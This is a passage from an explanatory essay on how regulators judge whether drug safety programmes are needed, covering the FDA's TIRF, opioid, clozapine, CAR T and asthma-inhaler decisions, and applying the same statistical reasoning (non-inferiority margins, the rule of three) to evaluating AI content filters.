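At first the manufacturers did not measure the goal directly. Their two-year assessment contained reports of adverse events that did not record whether the patient was opioid-tolerant. Another goal was to prevent dangerous switches between TIRF drugs. The manufacturers submitted a survey of whether prescribers knew about the danger, although insurance claims could have shown whether prescribers had switched patients correctly. In the survey, only 59% of prescribers and 47% of pharmacists correctly identified the condition the drugs were approved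 for. The FDA's reviewer could not tell whether the other prescribers did not know the approved use or did not care about it.

The FDA asked for better data after each assessment. In the four-year assessment, data on actual patients suggested that 42% had not been opioid-tolerant when first prescribed a TIRF drug. A year later, the manufacturers' figures ranged from 35 to 55%. The FDA also analysed 20 years of adverse events itself and found that rates of abuse, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, had risen after the programme began. In December 2017, it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal.

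Every enrolled prescriber had completed the training by then, yet 23% of those surveyed thought a patient could stay on a TIRF drug after stopping regular opioids, a mistake the course had linked to a higher risk of death. In the previous year's survey, some prescribers had reported prescribing the drugs for back pain or after surgery, partly because other drugs had failed. The programme had relied mostly on training, but in March 2019 the FDA announced a new design that would require documented proof of opioid tolerance for every outpatient prescription and a registry of patients.

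These figures show that many patients got a drug that was dangerous for them, but they don't show that the first programme achieved nothing. To judge that, the FDA needed to know how many patients lacked tolerance before 2011, and it asked for that comparison only after the four-year assessment. The rise in reported abuse is also hard to interpret, because a programme can increase reporting.

### Why good compliance is not enough

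Suppose 100,000 patients take a drug that requires a blood test before each supply, and 98% of them have the test. Over a year, 12 patients suffer the injury the test is meant to prevent. If 100 would have been injured without the rule, and the test prevents 90% of injuries among patients who have it, the rule prevented about 88 injuries. If only 12 would have been injured without the rule, it prevented none. The compliance rate and the number of injuries are the same in both cases, so a reviewer cannot tell them apart without estimating the harm that would occur without the safeguard.

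Compliance limits how much a safeguard can have achieved. If only 20% of patients had taken the test, and the others faced the same risk, the rule could not have prevented more than 20% of the injuries. High compliance raises that limit but doesn't show that the safeguard came close to it. Similarly, a classifier that blocks 99% of the attacks in a developer's tests could have prevented a large share of the harm, but the test result doesn't show that it did.

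The FDA met this problem in its programme for long-acting opioids, which began in 2012. The original goal was to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths from inappropriate prescribing and misuse. The main tool was voluntary training. Manufacturers had to reach 80,000 prescribers in two years, 160,000 in three and 192,000 in four, but they repeatedly missed these targets. The FDA had figures on harm from before the programme, but it could not attribute later changes to the programme because federal and state governments were running their own campaigns against opioid abuse, and some manufacturers' deceptive marketing undermined the training. In 2018 the agency changed the goal to educating prescribers. Progress towards that goal is much easier to measure, but the manufacturers could now achieve it without any fall in overdoses.

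### How well the assessments have worked

The inspector general's 2013 audit covered the latest assessments of 49 programmes. The FDA had concluded that 7 of the programmes were meeting all their goals and 21 were not. It could not tell for 17, and its reviewers had reached no conclusion on the other 4. Manufacturers had submitted 10 of the assessments late and had left information the FDA requested out of 23. They had also left the legally required evaluation of whether the elements to assure safe use were meeting their goals out of 7 assessments.

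The audit covers the first years of REMS, and 30 of the 49 programmes had no elements to assure safe use, so the figures may not describe the stricter programmes that remain today. They show that a legal duty to assess a safeguard does not guarantee a usable answer, partly because the FDA could fine a manufacturer for missing a legal deadline but not for leaving out data it had only requested. At the time of the audit, the FDA had taken no enforcement action even where it could.

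The FDA was also slow to review assessments. In 2013 HHS OIG found that the FDA had met its 60-day review goal for only one of 29 assessments. The agency later gave itself six months, but it took a year to review the five-year assessment of the fentanyl programme. For long-acting opioids, its comments often arrived too late for manufacturers to act on them before the next assessment was due. HHS OIG still lists all four recommendations from its 2020 report as open, including those for timely reviews and a request to Congress for stronger enforcement powers.

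In its *REMS Update* (2013), a set of slides for a stakeholder meeting, the FDA predicted that "associating particular interventions with outcomes will continue to be difficult". The agency's *Background Materials REMS Standardization and Evaluation Public Meeting* (2013) gives several reasons. Many drugs had a REMS from the day of approval, so there was no earlier period for comparison. The harms were often rare, and news coverage or other safety campaigns could change behaviour at the same time. Most measures therefore tracked how the programme was run. The agency also asked the public what evidence it should require before modifying or ending a REMS, but its later guidance on modifications gave no general answer.

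Later research found similar gaps. The FDA's logic model guidance summarises two studies, from 2020 and 2021, that compared REMS assessments with established methods for evaluating public health programmes. The studies found that the assessments needed more measures of health outcomes and a main measure of success for each programme. They also found a need to measure whether precautions had become part of normal care, which would help the FDA decide when it could drop a requirement. A manufacturer may file complete reports for years without collecting this evidence.

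### The European rules

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) covers the evaluation of such programmes in Module XVI of its drug safety guidelines, the Good Pharmacovigilance Practices, and completed the module's third revision in 2024. An early draft, which the FDA summarised in its 2013 background paper, had two main groups of measures. Process measures covered whether a company had carried out the programme, reached the right people and changed what they knew and did. Outcome measures covered how often the harm occurred and how severe it was, compared with an earlier period or an expected rate. The EMA also suggested that companies look for unintended effects.

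The European draft treated a doctor's improved knowledge as part of the process and counted only the harm itself as an outcome, whereas the American logic model treats improved knowledge as an outcome. The European labels are harder to misread, because a company cannot report a good survey result as a good outcome, but they do not make the harm any easier to measure.

A related European guideline, Module V on risk management plans, allows a company to remove a risk from its plan when, for instance, the precautions have become a full part of standard clinical practice, such as by entering treatment guidelines. Similar evidence would support ending a REMS under the logic model. In both systems, the company needs to know what doctors will do after the requirement ends, which current compliance does not predict well. A doctor who orders a blood test because the pharmacy will not release the drug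 without it may stop ordering the test once the pharmacy drops the requirement.

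## What evidence ended the clozapine and CAR T programmes

When the FDA reconsidered its safety programme (REMS) for clozapine, a drug for severe schizophrenia, it had to judge what doctors would do without a pharmacy check. Clozapine can destroy white blood cells, and pharmacies were supposed to supply it only after the prescriber had reported an acceptable blood count. The FDA removed the REMS on June 13, 2025, and about two weeks later ended the programmes for six CAR T cell therapies, which use a patient's own altered immune cells to attack blood cancers. In both cases it concluded that the danger remained but the programme was no longer needed to control it. Outsiders can check that reasoning much more easily for clozapine, because the FDA published its studies and put its questions to outside experts in public.

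### Clozapine and its blood tests

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that other medicines fail to control. In the trial that supported its approval, 30% of such patients responded to clozapine within six weeks, compared with 4% on the comparison drug. Clozapine also reduces suicidal behaviour. The FDA's briefing paper for its advisers, *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), gives this background and the agency's evidence on the programme.

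The clozapine programme monitored patients for severe neutropenia, a shortage of the white blood cells that fight bacterial infection. Doctors diagnose it when the absolute neutrophil count falls below 500 per microlitre of blood. When the FDA approved clozapine in 1989, it estimated that 1.3% of patients would develop the condition within a year. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. By August 1997, with weekly blood tests in place, 3% of 585 cases had been fatal. Treatment for neutropenia also improved, so the tests may not explain the whole fall.

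The FDA had relaxed the testing schedule twice before. At first, patients needed a test every week for as long as they took the drug. In 1998 the agency changed this to every two weeks after the first six months, and in 2005 to every four weeks after the first year. Before the 1998 change, the manufacturer Novartis analysed data on 96,821 patients and projected 3.6 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years if all testing stopped after six months (one patient-year is one patient treated for one year). It compared this with the rates for two drugs sold without compulsory blood tests, which were 3 and at least 8. The FDA's advisers recommended making the tests optional after a year, but the agency kept them compulsory.

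### A programme the FDA never fully enforced

Manufacturers ran six registries until 2015, when the FDA approved a single REMS to replace them. The merger, which involved 50,000 prescribers and 90,000 patient records, went badly. In 2016 the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would go without clozapine if the new system required a current blood count, so the FDA enforced only some of the requirements. In November 2021 the manufacturers switched to another computer system, which also disrupted treatment, and the FDA stopped enforcing the main requirements.

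By late 2024 nobody had to take part in the clozapine programme, although the FDA estimated that about 65% of outpatients on the drug still did. Many doctors and patients testified at the advisory meeting that pharmacists still refused to supply clozapine without the paperwork, according to PsychiatryOnline's *FDA Panel Votes Overwhelmingly to Abolish Clozapine REMS* (2024). Some patients who had taken the blood test were turned away because of a reporting error.

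This partial enforcement could have let the FDA compare patients inside and outside the programme, but it could not tell which patients in its studies belonged to which group. The programme's records were also unreliable. After the 2021 switch, some staff entered neutrophil counts in thousands, so a healthy count of 8,000 went in as 8, which the system recorded as severe neutropenia. The number of patients with a recorded severe result rose from 176 in one reporting period to 5,467 in the next. Over the last two assessments, prescribers reported harm from neutropenia in about 700 patients, but the manufacturers could give an outcome for only seven of them.

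### The three questions and the studies

The agency's removal notice, FDA (2025), lists three questions that it set out to answer:

- Has the risk of severe neutropenia changed since 1989?
- Has health professionals' knowledge of the risk, and of the need for monitoring, changed since then?
- How far do they actually monitor patients' blood counts?

The FDA reviewed the medical literature and reports of adverse events. It also worked with Brigham and Women's Hospital and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a large health system for veterans. For other studies, it used Sentinel, its own system for analysing insurance claims and health records.

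| Study | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| VA health records, 1999–2023 | 6,488 new patients | 0.4% developed severe neutropenia within a year |
| Brigham comparison with olanzapine, another antipsychotic | 16,873 matched patients on each drug | In the first six months, 5.9 hospital stays with neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years, against 2.7 on olanzapine |
| Brigham study of blood testing | 62,003 new courses of treatment | 63% began with a recent blood test; the median in the first six months was 2.1 tests a month |
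| Sentinel study of blood testing | About 207,000 new courses | At most 10% had no gap longer than ten days between tests in the first six months |
| Sentinel study of test results | 2,223 new courses with complete results | 8 cases of severe neutropenia per 1,000 patient-years |
| Sentinel review of medical records | 2,525 new courses, with usable records for 6 cases of neutropenia | One serious infection and no deaths |

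The FDA considered the VA study the most reliable on risk because its records included nearly all blood results. Severe neutropenia was most common in the first three months, at 9.6 cases per 1,000 patient-years. The rate fell to about 1 between the first and fifth years, and new cases still appeared after that. The one-year figure of 0.4% is about a third of the 1989 estimate, but the agency did not conclude that the drug had become safer. VA doctors may have tested more reliably than others, and some stopped clozapine at the first mild fall in the neutrophil count, earlier than the label advises. Both practices would prevent severe cases. The VA's patients were also mostly men, and many had other illnesses.

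Two VA patients died, probably because of neutropenia from clozapine, a rate of about 3 deaths per 10,000 patients (95% confidence interval roughly 0.4 to 11). A study of Finland's national records, which the FDA also reviewed, found a similar rate, with 4 of 14,037 clozapine patients dying within 30 days of a diagnosis of severe neutropenia. Both rates come from patients whose doctors were mostly testing their blood.

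The Brigham researchers confirmed that clozapine carries a higher risk of neutropenia than olanzapine. They matched patients on the two drugs on 101 characteristics and found about twice as many hospital stays with a neutropenia diagnosis in the clozapine group in the first six months. When they counted only stays where neutropenia was the main diagnosis, the rate was 12 times as high, but there were so few cases that the confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 94. They had no blood results and relied on diagnosis codes in insurance claims. The Sentinel study gives some reason to distrust such codes, since nine of the ten severe cases with a code had no blood result to support it.

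### How often doctors tested

Under the label, patients should have about four tests a month in the first six months. The Brigham figure was about half that. The Sentinel median was 3.1 in the latest period among patients who had not taken clozapine in the previous six months. Roughly a fifth of courses had no recorded test. These figures probably understate testing, because insurance claims miss many tests that hospitals include in a single bill. After the first six months, when the label recommends fewer tests, the number of tests came closer to the recommendation.

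The Sentinel figures also show a decline in testing that might have worried the agency. Among all new courses, the median in the first six months fell from 2.3 tests a month in 2010–2015, when the older registries were running, to 2.1 in 2015–2019 and 1.6 in 2020–2023. The share with no visible test rose from 16% to 22%. One would expect this decline if enforcement had made doctors test more. But the pandemic also reduced testing, and the mix of public and private insurance in the data changed between the periods, so the trend is only weak evidence. The FDA concluded that it did not know how much the programme affected testing.

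### What doctors knew

In surveys for the REMS assessments, certified prescribers answered 86% of questions about the risk correctly in 2017 and 93% in 2024. The FDA also pointed to treatment guidelines, online reference works and medical training. Psychiatrists now have more experience with neutropenia, because several newer antipsychotics carry warnings about it.

The evidence was thinner for doctors who might start prescribing clozapine once the programme ended. In one survey of 164 trainee psychiatrists, only 18% felt very comfortable starting a patient on it. Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the advisory committee, objected that the FDA had assessed knowledge mainly among people who had already chosen to enrol. She wanted evidence about nurses and other non-physician prescribers, and about doctors who avoided the drug (FDA transcript, *Joint Meeting of the Drug Safety and Risk Management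 Advisory Committee*, 2024).

### The burden on patients

About 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while the FDA estimated that between 814,000 and 1.2 million had schizophrenia that resisted other treatment. The programme was only one reason for this gap. Clozapine has other serious side effects, including seizures and inflammation of the heart, and some patients refuse blood tests no matter who asks for them. The number of patients stayed fairly steady between 2016 and 2023 even as enforcement tightened and loosened, so the programme probably did not cause most of the gap.

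Interrupted treatment is a separate harm, which annual totals can hide. A patient who suddenly stops clozapine may relapse into psychosis, and has to restart at a low dose. The briefing paper originally gave a manufacturers' estimate that full enforcement could delay or stop treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a list of corrections, the FDA (2024) replaced this with a count of 64,208 patients who had obtained the drug through the programme's exceptions. The count is firmer than the estimate, but it does not show how many of these patients would have missed doses without the exceptions.

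Brigham researchers and the FDA surveyed 196 doctors who had recently prescribed clozapine. Of these, 60% reported frequent delays because of the required tests, but 68% thought the requirement's advantages outweighed its disadvantages. The survey did not include doctors who had stopped prescribing clozapine because of the programme.

### Two votes of 14 to 1

On November 19, 2024, two FDA advisory committees met jointly and heard 29 public presentations. Members voted 14 to 1 that it was not "necessary to ensure safe use" for prescribers to document blood counts and pharmacies to verify them through the REMS. They also voted 14 to 1 that the programme's compulsory education was not necessary. The FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) gives the wording of both questions.

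The members generally agreed that doctors should keep testing, but they had different reasons for dropping the requirement. Most trusted doctors to follow the label, as they do for cancer drugs with comparable risks and no REMS. Others accepted that some patients would miss tests. Dublin thought testing might slip, but considered the harm from lost prescriptions far greater. Jacob Ballon, a psychiatrist at Stanford, would rather give clozapine to a homeless patient who might miss blood tests than withhold it. Only the first argument depends on doctors continuing to test, because the second accepts some additional neutropenia for the sake of access.

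Walter Dunn, a psychiatrist at the VA in Los Angeles, cast the only dissenting vote both times. He saw a possible role for compulsory tests in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. He wanted a simpler system, in which doctors, patients and pharmacies could easily skip a test if requiring it would keep someone from getting the drug. He also favoured keeping the training requirement, as the FDA does for the antidepressant esketamine.

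His 18-week rule fits the evidence on timing well, and it would have ended the checks for most patients. The main objections were practical. Megan Ehret, a pharmacy professor, said that pharmacies should have no part in such a rule, because they would keep setting their own policies and patients would keep missing doses. The parts of the REMS also depended on one another. An FDA official explained that compulsory training for prescribers would require certified pharmacies too, since somebody has to check that each prescription comes from a trained prescriber. A regulator that keeps one part of a safeguard may therefore have to keep most of the others.

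Gopal Vyas, another psychiatrist, said he would at first have supported the 18-week rule but changed his mind after hearing from patients and families. Many had described relapses, self-harm and suicide after a pharmacy refused a prescription. Their accounts were important evidence of a burden that the claims data could not capture. But they were one-sided, because patients know when they have been refused a prescription but not when a compulsory test has saved them from a fatal infection.

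In February 2025 the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine programme and told the manufacturers to end it (Psychiatric News, *FDA Announces Elimination of Clozapine REMS*, 2025). After the formal removal in June, the label kept its most prominent warning about severe neutropenia and the same recommended testing schedule, and patients received a new leaflet. The FDA still describes frequent testing as necessary, but pharmacists no longer have to see a result before supplying the drug.

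### Why a safeguard can become unnecessary while the risk remains

The value of a safeguard depends on how much it changes what people do, as well as on the size of the danger. Let N be the number of patients and r the chance that a patient develops severe neutropenia. Let d be the amount by which testing lowers the chance of dying from it. Finally, let m₁ be the share of patients who get tested with the programme and m₀ the share who would get tested without it. The programme then prevents

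N × r × d × (m₁ − m₀)

deaths. If doctors would test just as many patients anyway, the result is zero, however dangerous the drug is.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 new patients develop severe neutropenia, and that it kills 35% of those without tests but only 3% of those with them, as in the early reports and the 1997 data. If the programme raises the share of patients tested from 80% to 90%, it prevents about 3 deaths. If it raises the share from 20% to 90%, it prevents about 22. (Better treatment has probably lowered the true numbers, and testing also prevents some severe cases from developing, which this simple version ignores.)

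The FDA had good evidence on r, fairly good evidence that d was substantial, and almost none on the difference between m₁ and m₀. It had kept prescriber certification for mifepristone because of a similar gap, yet it ended the clozapine programme. Clozapine patients had no equivalent drug to switch to, and the agency gave their testimony about the programme's burden more weight than it had given to surveys and interviews about mifepristone, which may explain the different decisions.

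### The CAR T programmes

To make a CAR T therapy, doctors collect a patient's T cells, a type of immune cell, and a laboratory alters them to recognise a protein on the cancer. The hospital then infuses the altered cells back into the patient. The programmes for six products ended together: Abecma, Breyanzi, Carvykti, Kymriah, Tecartus and Yescarta. These products treat cancers such as multiple myeloma, lymphoma and leukaemia.

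CAR T treatments can cause cytokine release syndrome, an immune overreaction that may lead to high fever, dangerously low blood pressure and organ failure. They can also cause neurological problems such as confusion and seizures. Under the REMS, only certified hospitals and their clinics could give the treatments, and they had to keep tocilizumab, which treats the syndrome, immediately available on site.

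In its safety notice of June 26, 2025, the FDA (2025) cited two of the usual statutory grounds: the balance of benefit and risk, and the burden on the health care system. Its three main reasons were that specialists had established guidelines for managing the reactions, that they had extensive experience with them, and that reports of both kinds of reaction had "remained stable". In an FDA press release, Richard Pazdur, the head of the agency's cancer centre, added that hospitals had become better at recognising and treating these reactions.

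The notice contains no figures for any of this, and "stable" could refer to either the number of reports or the rate per patient. If use was growing, a stable number would mean a falling rate, which would be reassuring. Either way, the reports cover only certified hospitals.

The agency shortened several precautions on the labels at the same time. Patients now need monitoring for at least two weeks, with daily checks for at least the first week. They should stay near a health care facility for two weeks, down from four, and avoid driving for two weeks, down from eight (Ryan 2025, *FDA Removes REMS Programs*). The FDA expected these changes to help rural patients in particular, who might otherwise have to stay near a distant hospital for a month.

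Data on the timing of reactions support the two-week limits, at least for Breyanzi, one of the six products. An analysis presented at a cancer conference in 2025 covered 381 trial patients and 430 patients in ordinary care, all of whom had developed cytokine release syndrome. The syndrome began by day 15 in 98% of the trial patients and 97% of those in ordinary care. Of the 22 later cases, 18 were mild or moderate, one was severe and three were of unknown severity. Ryan does not report that the FDA used this analysis. The analysis helps show how long patients need monitoring, but it does not address whether hospitals need certification.

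### How the two decisions compare

| | Clozapine | CAR T therapies |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence | Designs, results and weaknesses of each study | A short list of reasons without figures |
| Public advice | A day-long meeting and two votes | No committee mentioned in either announcement |
| What ended | Enrolment of prescribers, pharmacies and patients; reporting of blood counts | Certification of hospitals; compulsory stock of tocilizumab |
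| What remained | Label warning, patient leaflet and the full testing schedule | Label warning, patient leaflet, shorter monitoring and 15-year safety studies |

The protections that remained are weaker than they may look. For clozapine, the testing schedule is now only advice to the doctor. For CAR T, the 15-year studies look for second cancers and other long-term harm, so they are not designed to catch a hospital that treats an early reaction badly. However, each CAR T dose is made from the patient's own cells, so the manufacturer has to deal with a particular hospital every time and, unlike the maker of an ordinary tablet, has an opportunity to check that the hospital is ready.

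The FDA did not state in advance what result would have made it keep the clozapine programme. If doctors had tested patients every week, the agency could have argued that they did not need the programme to make them test. They tested less often, and the agency stressed that few patients had died despite the imperfect testing. Since either finding about testing could support removal, the case depended mainly on the number of deaths and serious infections. A higher death rate among patients outside the programme would have been a strong reason to keep it, but the agency had no way to check for one.

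For CAR T, a rise in severe reactions or a large share of reactions after the second week would presumably have counted against the change. Without a published rate or limit, nobody outside the agency can tell how large a rise would have been enough to prevent it. A public limit was perhaps less needed here, because the reactions usually appear within days and specialists already watch for them closely.

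Both decisions also relied on the track record of experienced clinicians to open the treatments to less experienced ones. If ending the programmes improves access, as the FDA hopes, more patients will be treated by family doctors who have never managed neutropenia, or in hospitals that have rarely seen cytokine release syndrome.

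## How to estimate harm without the safeguard

The FDA had fairly good estimates of how many clozapine patients died of neutropenia, but it could not compare patients inside the programme with patients outside it. Most people who want to relax a safeguard have the same problem. If h₁ is the rate of harm with the safeguard on and h₀ is the rate with it off, removing the safeguard would raise the rate by h₀ − h₁, but the records can only be used to estimate h₁. A low h₁ could mean that the safeguard works very well or that it was never needed.

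### Where to find the missing comparison

To estimate h₀, someone has to find or create a situation without the safeguard. The strongest method is a randomised comparison, in which a developer switches the safeguard off for some users, chosen at random, and leaves it on for the rest. Both groups should then contain about the same share of attackers, so the safeguard is the most likely cause of any later difference in harm. The developer should randomise by user rather than by request, because a user who gets a refusal may just ask again.

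Trials that lift a safeguard for some users often understate the harm. Organisers tend to leave out the people at highest risk, and a short trial may end before attackers learn that the restriction is gone. Trials can also overstate the harm if attackers who still face the restriction keep opening new accounts until one is exempt. Nobody should run such a trial for the gravest dangers, because it would give some users the means to cause the disaster the safeguard exists to prevent.

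A company can also estimate harm from a lapse or temporary suspension, by comparing harm during the gap with harm before and after it. A court order created such a gap when it suspended mifepristone's in-person rule, and a software fault creates one when it turns off an AI company's filter for a few days. Other things may have changed at the same time, as they did in the pandemic. People also keep their old habits for a while, so a short lapse is a poor guide to what would happen after a year. Doctors go on ordering the blood test they ordered before, and would-be attackers who haven't heard about the fault don't send requests they expect the system to refuse.

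A weaker method is to look at places that never had the rule or have dropped it, such as Canada for mifepristone. For AI, the comparison might be with a rival's model or a group of customers exempt from the rule. Comparing changes is better than comparing levels. If complications rise from 10 to 12 per 10,000 patients in a country that drops a rule, and from 10 to 11 in a similar country that keeps it, dropping the rule probably accounts for one of the two extra cases. This assumes that complications would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. The places without a rule may also be the ones that needed it least. Vetted biologists, for example, would probably misuse an unrestricted model less often than the general public.

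Reviewing blocked cases provides weaker evidence still, but it is often the easiest method for AI. A developer can read the requests its filter blocked and judge how many were dangerous, whereas a pharmacy that refuses to supply a drug never learns what the drug would have done to the patient. But the number of dangerous requests is not the number of injuries they would have caused. The review also misses people who never asked because they expected a refusal, and reviewers make mistakes. Because it covers only what the old filter caught, the developer still has to test what the new one lets through. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026, it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks and checked that the new filter would "generally" still catch harmful content, but it didn't publish the share of harmful requests the filter missed.

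The last source of evidence is expert judgement, which is available even when there are no data but is then hard to check. A rare check came from a randomised trial by the research group Active Site, which tested how much language models improve people's laboratory skills in biology. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of prediction) forecast the result more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After the forecasters had seen the result and each other's answers, their estimates of the wider danger moved much closer together, but this agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

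### Testing against a margin

After comparing harm with and without a safeguard, a developer can use a non-inferiority test to decide whether the difference is small enough. The developer decides in advance the largest increase in harm it will accept, then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the increase. It relaxes the safeguard only if the interval's upper limit is below that maximum.

With a margin of 1.5, meaning that harm may rise by at most half, four possible results would come out like this:

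| 95% confidence interval for harm without the safeguard, relative to harm with it | Statistically significant increase? | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.3 | No | Pass |
| 0.7 to 2.2 | No | Fail, because the data are too thin |
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Yes | Pass, because the increase is real but tolerable |
| 1.2 to 1.9 | Yes | Fail |

The second row shows the main reason to use the test. A developer with too little data fails, so the burden of proof stays with whoever wants the change. The third row may be harder to accept, because a developer can pass while showing that more people will be harmed. That is defensible only if the developer explained beforehand why the benefits would justify that much additional harm.

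### The asthma inhaler trials

The FDA used this test when it reconsidered its warning on certain asthma inhalers. Long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) relax the muscles around the airways, and most patients take them with an inhaled corticosteroid, which reduces inflammation. In a large trial of the LABA salmeterol, which ended early in 2003, 13 patients on the drug died of asthma, compared with 3 on placebo. The FDA responded in 2005 with a boxed warning, its most prominent kind. Many doctors suspected the danger came from taking a LABA without enough corticosteroid, but the trial had not controlled which patients took a corticosteroid.

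Earlier data could not show whether long-acting beta-agonists (LABAs) increased the risk of serious asthma events when taken with a corticosteroid. The FDA pooled 110 trials with 60,954 participants. Among patients required to take a corticosteroid, it found 0.25 extra serious asthma events per 1,000 people on a LABA, with a confidence interval from 1.69 fewer to 2.18 more. Another research team reported that LABAs raised the risk of death or intubation (a breathing tube) eightfold even with a corticosteroid. Malcolm Sears, in *The FDA-mandated trial of safety of long-acting beta-agonists in asthma*, objected that the groups in that analysis had not always taken equal doses of the corticosteroid, so nobody could tell which drug made the difference. Similarly, if a developer relaxes a filter on the same day it launches a new model, it cannot tell which change caused any difference in harm.

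In 2011 the FDA required LABA manufacturers to run new trials. Each trial randomly assigned patients to a corticosteroid with or without a LABA for 26 weeks. The main outcome was a hospital stay, intubation or death caused by asthma. A committee that did not know which treatment a patient had received decided whether asthma was the cause. Each trial had to rule out a doubling of risk in adults and adolescents, or a 2.7-fold increase in children.

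The margin largely determined the size of the trials. Stempel (2016), reporting on the salmeterol trial, gives the assumptions: 0.75% of patients on the corticosteroid alone would have a serious event, and the trial should have a 90% chance of passing if the LABA added no risk. With a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, the standard formula for the number of events is

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 87

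where 2 is the margin. At a rate of 0.75%, a trial needs 11,664 patients to produce 87 events. A margin of 1.5 would have required about 256 events and 34,000 patients in each trial, and a margin of 1.2 about 169,000 patients.

All four completed trials passed:

| Trial | Patients | Serious events relative to corticosteroid alone (95% confidence interval) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmeterol, age 12 and over | 11,679 | 1.03 (0.64 to 1.66) | 2.0 |
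| Formoterol with budesonide, age 12 and over | 11,693 | 1.07 (0.70 to 1.65) | 2.0 |
| Formoterol with mometasone, age 12 and over | 11,729 | 1.22 (0.76 to 1.94) | 2.0 |
| Salmeterol, age 4 to 11 | 6,208 | 1.29 (0.73 to 2.27) | 2.7 |

The FDA (2017) reviewed data on 41,297 patients and, that December, removed the boxed warning from inhalers that combine the two drugs but kept it on LABAs sold alone. For adults and adolescents together, it calculated a ratio of 1.10, with an upper limit of 1.44. Patients on the combination also had fewer asthma attacks. The agency noted that the trials "were not designed to show that there is no increase in risk". Its reviewers considered the evidence strong enough to act without an advisory committee, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA: Compelling evidence demands quick action*.

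### Was the margin too generous?

A doubling of serious asthma attacks is a lot to tolerate, but the adult data were much better than the margin required. Busse (2018) led an independent analysis of 36,010 patients, including those in a fourth, unfinished trial. It found serious events in 0.60% of patients on the corticosteroid alone and an upper limit of 1.43 on the ratio. At that upper limit, the LABA would have caused about 2.6 extra events per 1,000 patients over six months. The children's trial is less reassuring. Its upper limit of 2.27 would have failed the adult margin, so it passed only because the FDA had allowed more uncertainty for children.

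Suissa and Ariel (2013), in *US Food and Drug Administration-mandated trials of long-acting β-agonists*, warned before the results were known that the design could hide a risk. Many participants were already taking a LABA, and those assigned to the corticosteroid alone had to stop. If stopping made their asthma worse, the LABA would look safer than it was. They estimated that this could lower the ratio by around 20%. Correcting for a bias of that size would raise the combined upper limit from 1.44 to about 1.8, which still passes, but the mometasone trial would fail because its limit would rise from 1.94 to about 2.4.

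They also pointed out that requiring a drug to pass several trials makes an unlucky failure more likely. If a harmless drug has a 90% chance of passing each of five trials, the chance that it fails at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. They urged the FDA to decide in advance how it would interpret mixed results. An AI company that tests a relaxed filter separately in ten languages needs a similar rule.

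The most serious criticism is of the outcome the trials measured, rather than the margin. The original worry was about deaths, but nearly all the events in the trials were hospital stays. Sears calculated that a trial of deaths alone would need over four million patients, and called the planned trial "grossly underpowered". Based on earlier FDA analyses, Busse's committee had expected about 0.06% of patients, or around 22 people, to die of asthma. Two did, both in the LABA group. In TheNNT's *Combining Long-Acting Beta Agonists (LABAs) and Corticosteroids For Asthma in Adults*, Shahriar Zehtabchi argues that the companies enrolled the wrong people, because they excluded anyone with a history of life-threatening asthma. He also notes that the older salmeterol trial had found extra deaths but no difference in hospital stays. An outcome made up mostly of hospital stays might have missed that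 danger.

In the FDA's pooled analysis of 110 trials, LABAs increased hospital stays by about 2.6 per 1,000 patients, so hospital stays were a reasonable warning sign even if one trial had not shown the increase. The trials are good evidence about serious attacks in ordinary patients but, as the FDA's reviewers acknowledged, weak evidence about deaths and about the patients most likely to die. AI developers can also miss serious harm if they count all breaches of their usage policy as a single outcome, because hundreds of trivial breaches would hide a change in the few dangerous ones.

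### When a review finds nothing

A developer that reviews blocked requests may find no harmful ones at all. Suppose the true chance that a request is harmful is p. The chance that a random sample of n requests contains no harmful ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

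p ≈ 3/n

If nobody finds a harmful case among n cases, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting new operations with no deaths. A surgeon with 100 successful operations and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3%.

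The rule gives a one-sided limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a two-sided version, the Clopper-Pearson interval, to harmful answers from AI models. The interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, which raises the upper limit for a sample with no harmful answers to about 3.7/n. The developer should choose between the two versions before the review.

Some statisticians think the rule ignores too much information. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using Bayesian methods to combine the clean sample with whatever else is known. These methods start from a prior, a description of how likely each possible rate seemed beforehand. After 3,000 clean cases, two common priors meant to express ignorance imply different average rates, about 1 in 3,000 and about 1 in 6,000. A prior based on real knowledge, such as an audit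 of a similar filter, would be better than either. But the developer who wants the change would usually choose the prior. An outside reviewer could choose it instead, or the developer could report the plain 3/n limit alongside its own estimate.

### An invented example: medicine doses

Suppose a chatbot refuses all questions about medicine doses. Its filter blocks 200,000 requests a week. Most come from patients, parents and carers, but a few come from people who intend to harm themselves or someone else. The company wants to answer these questions. Before it looks at any data, it writes down what counts as a harmful request and decides that it will accept at most 10 a week.

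Reviewers read a random sample of 3,000 blocked requests and find nothing harmful. The upper limit on the rate of harmful requests is then 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would be 200 of the 200,000 requests blocked each week. The most the company allows is 10 a week, or 1 in 20,000. To show that the rate is below that, reviewers would have to read a random sample of 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 blocked requests and find none harmful.

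If the reviewers do find harmful cases, the company needs a larger sample:

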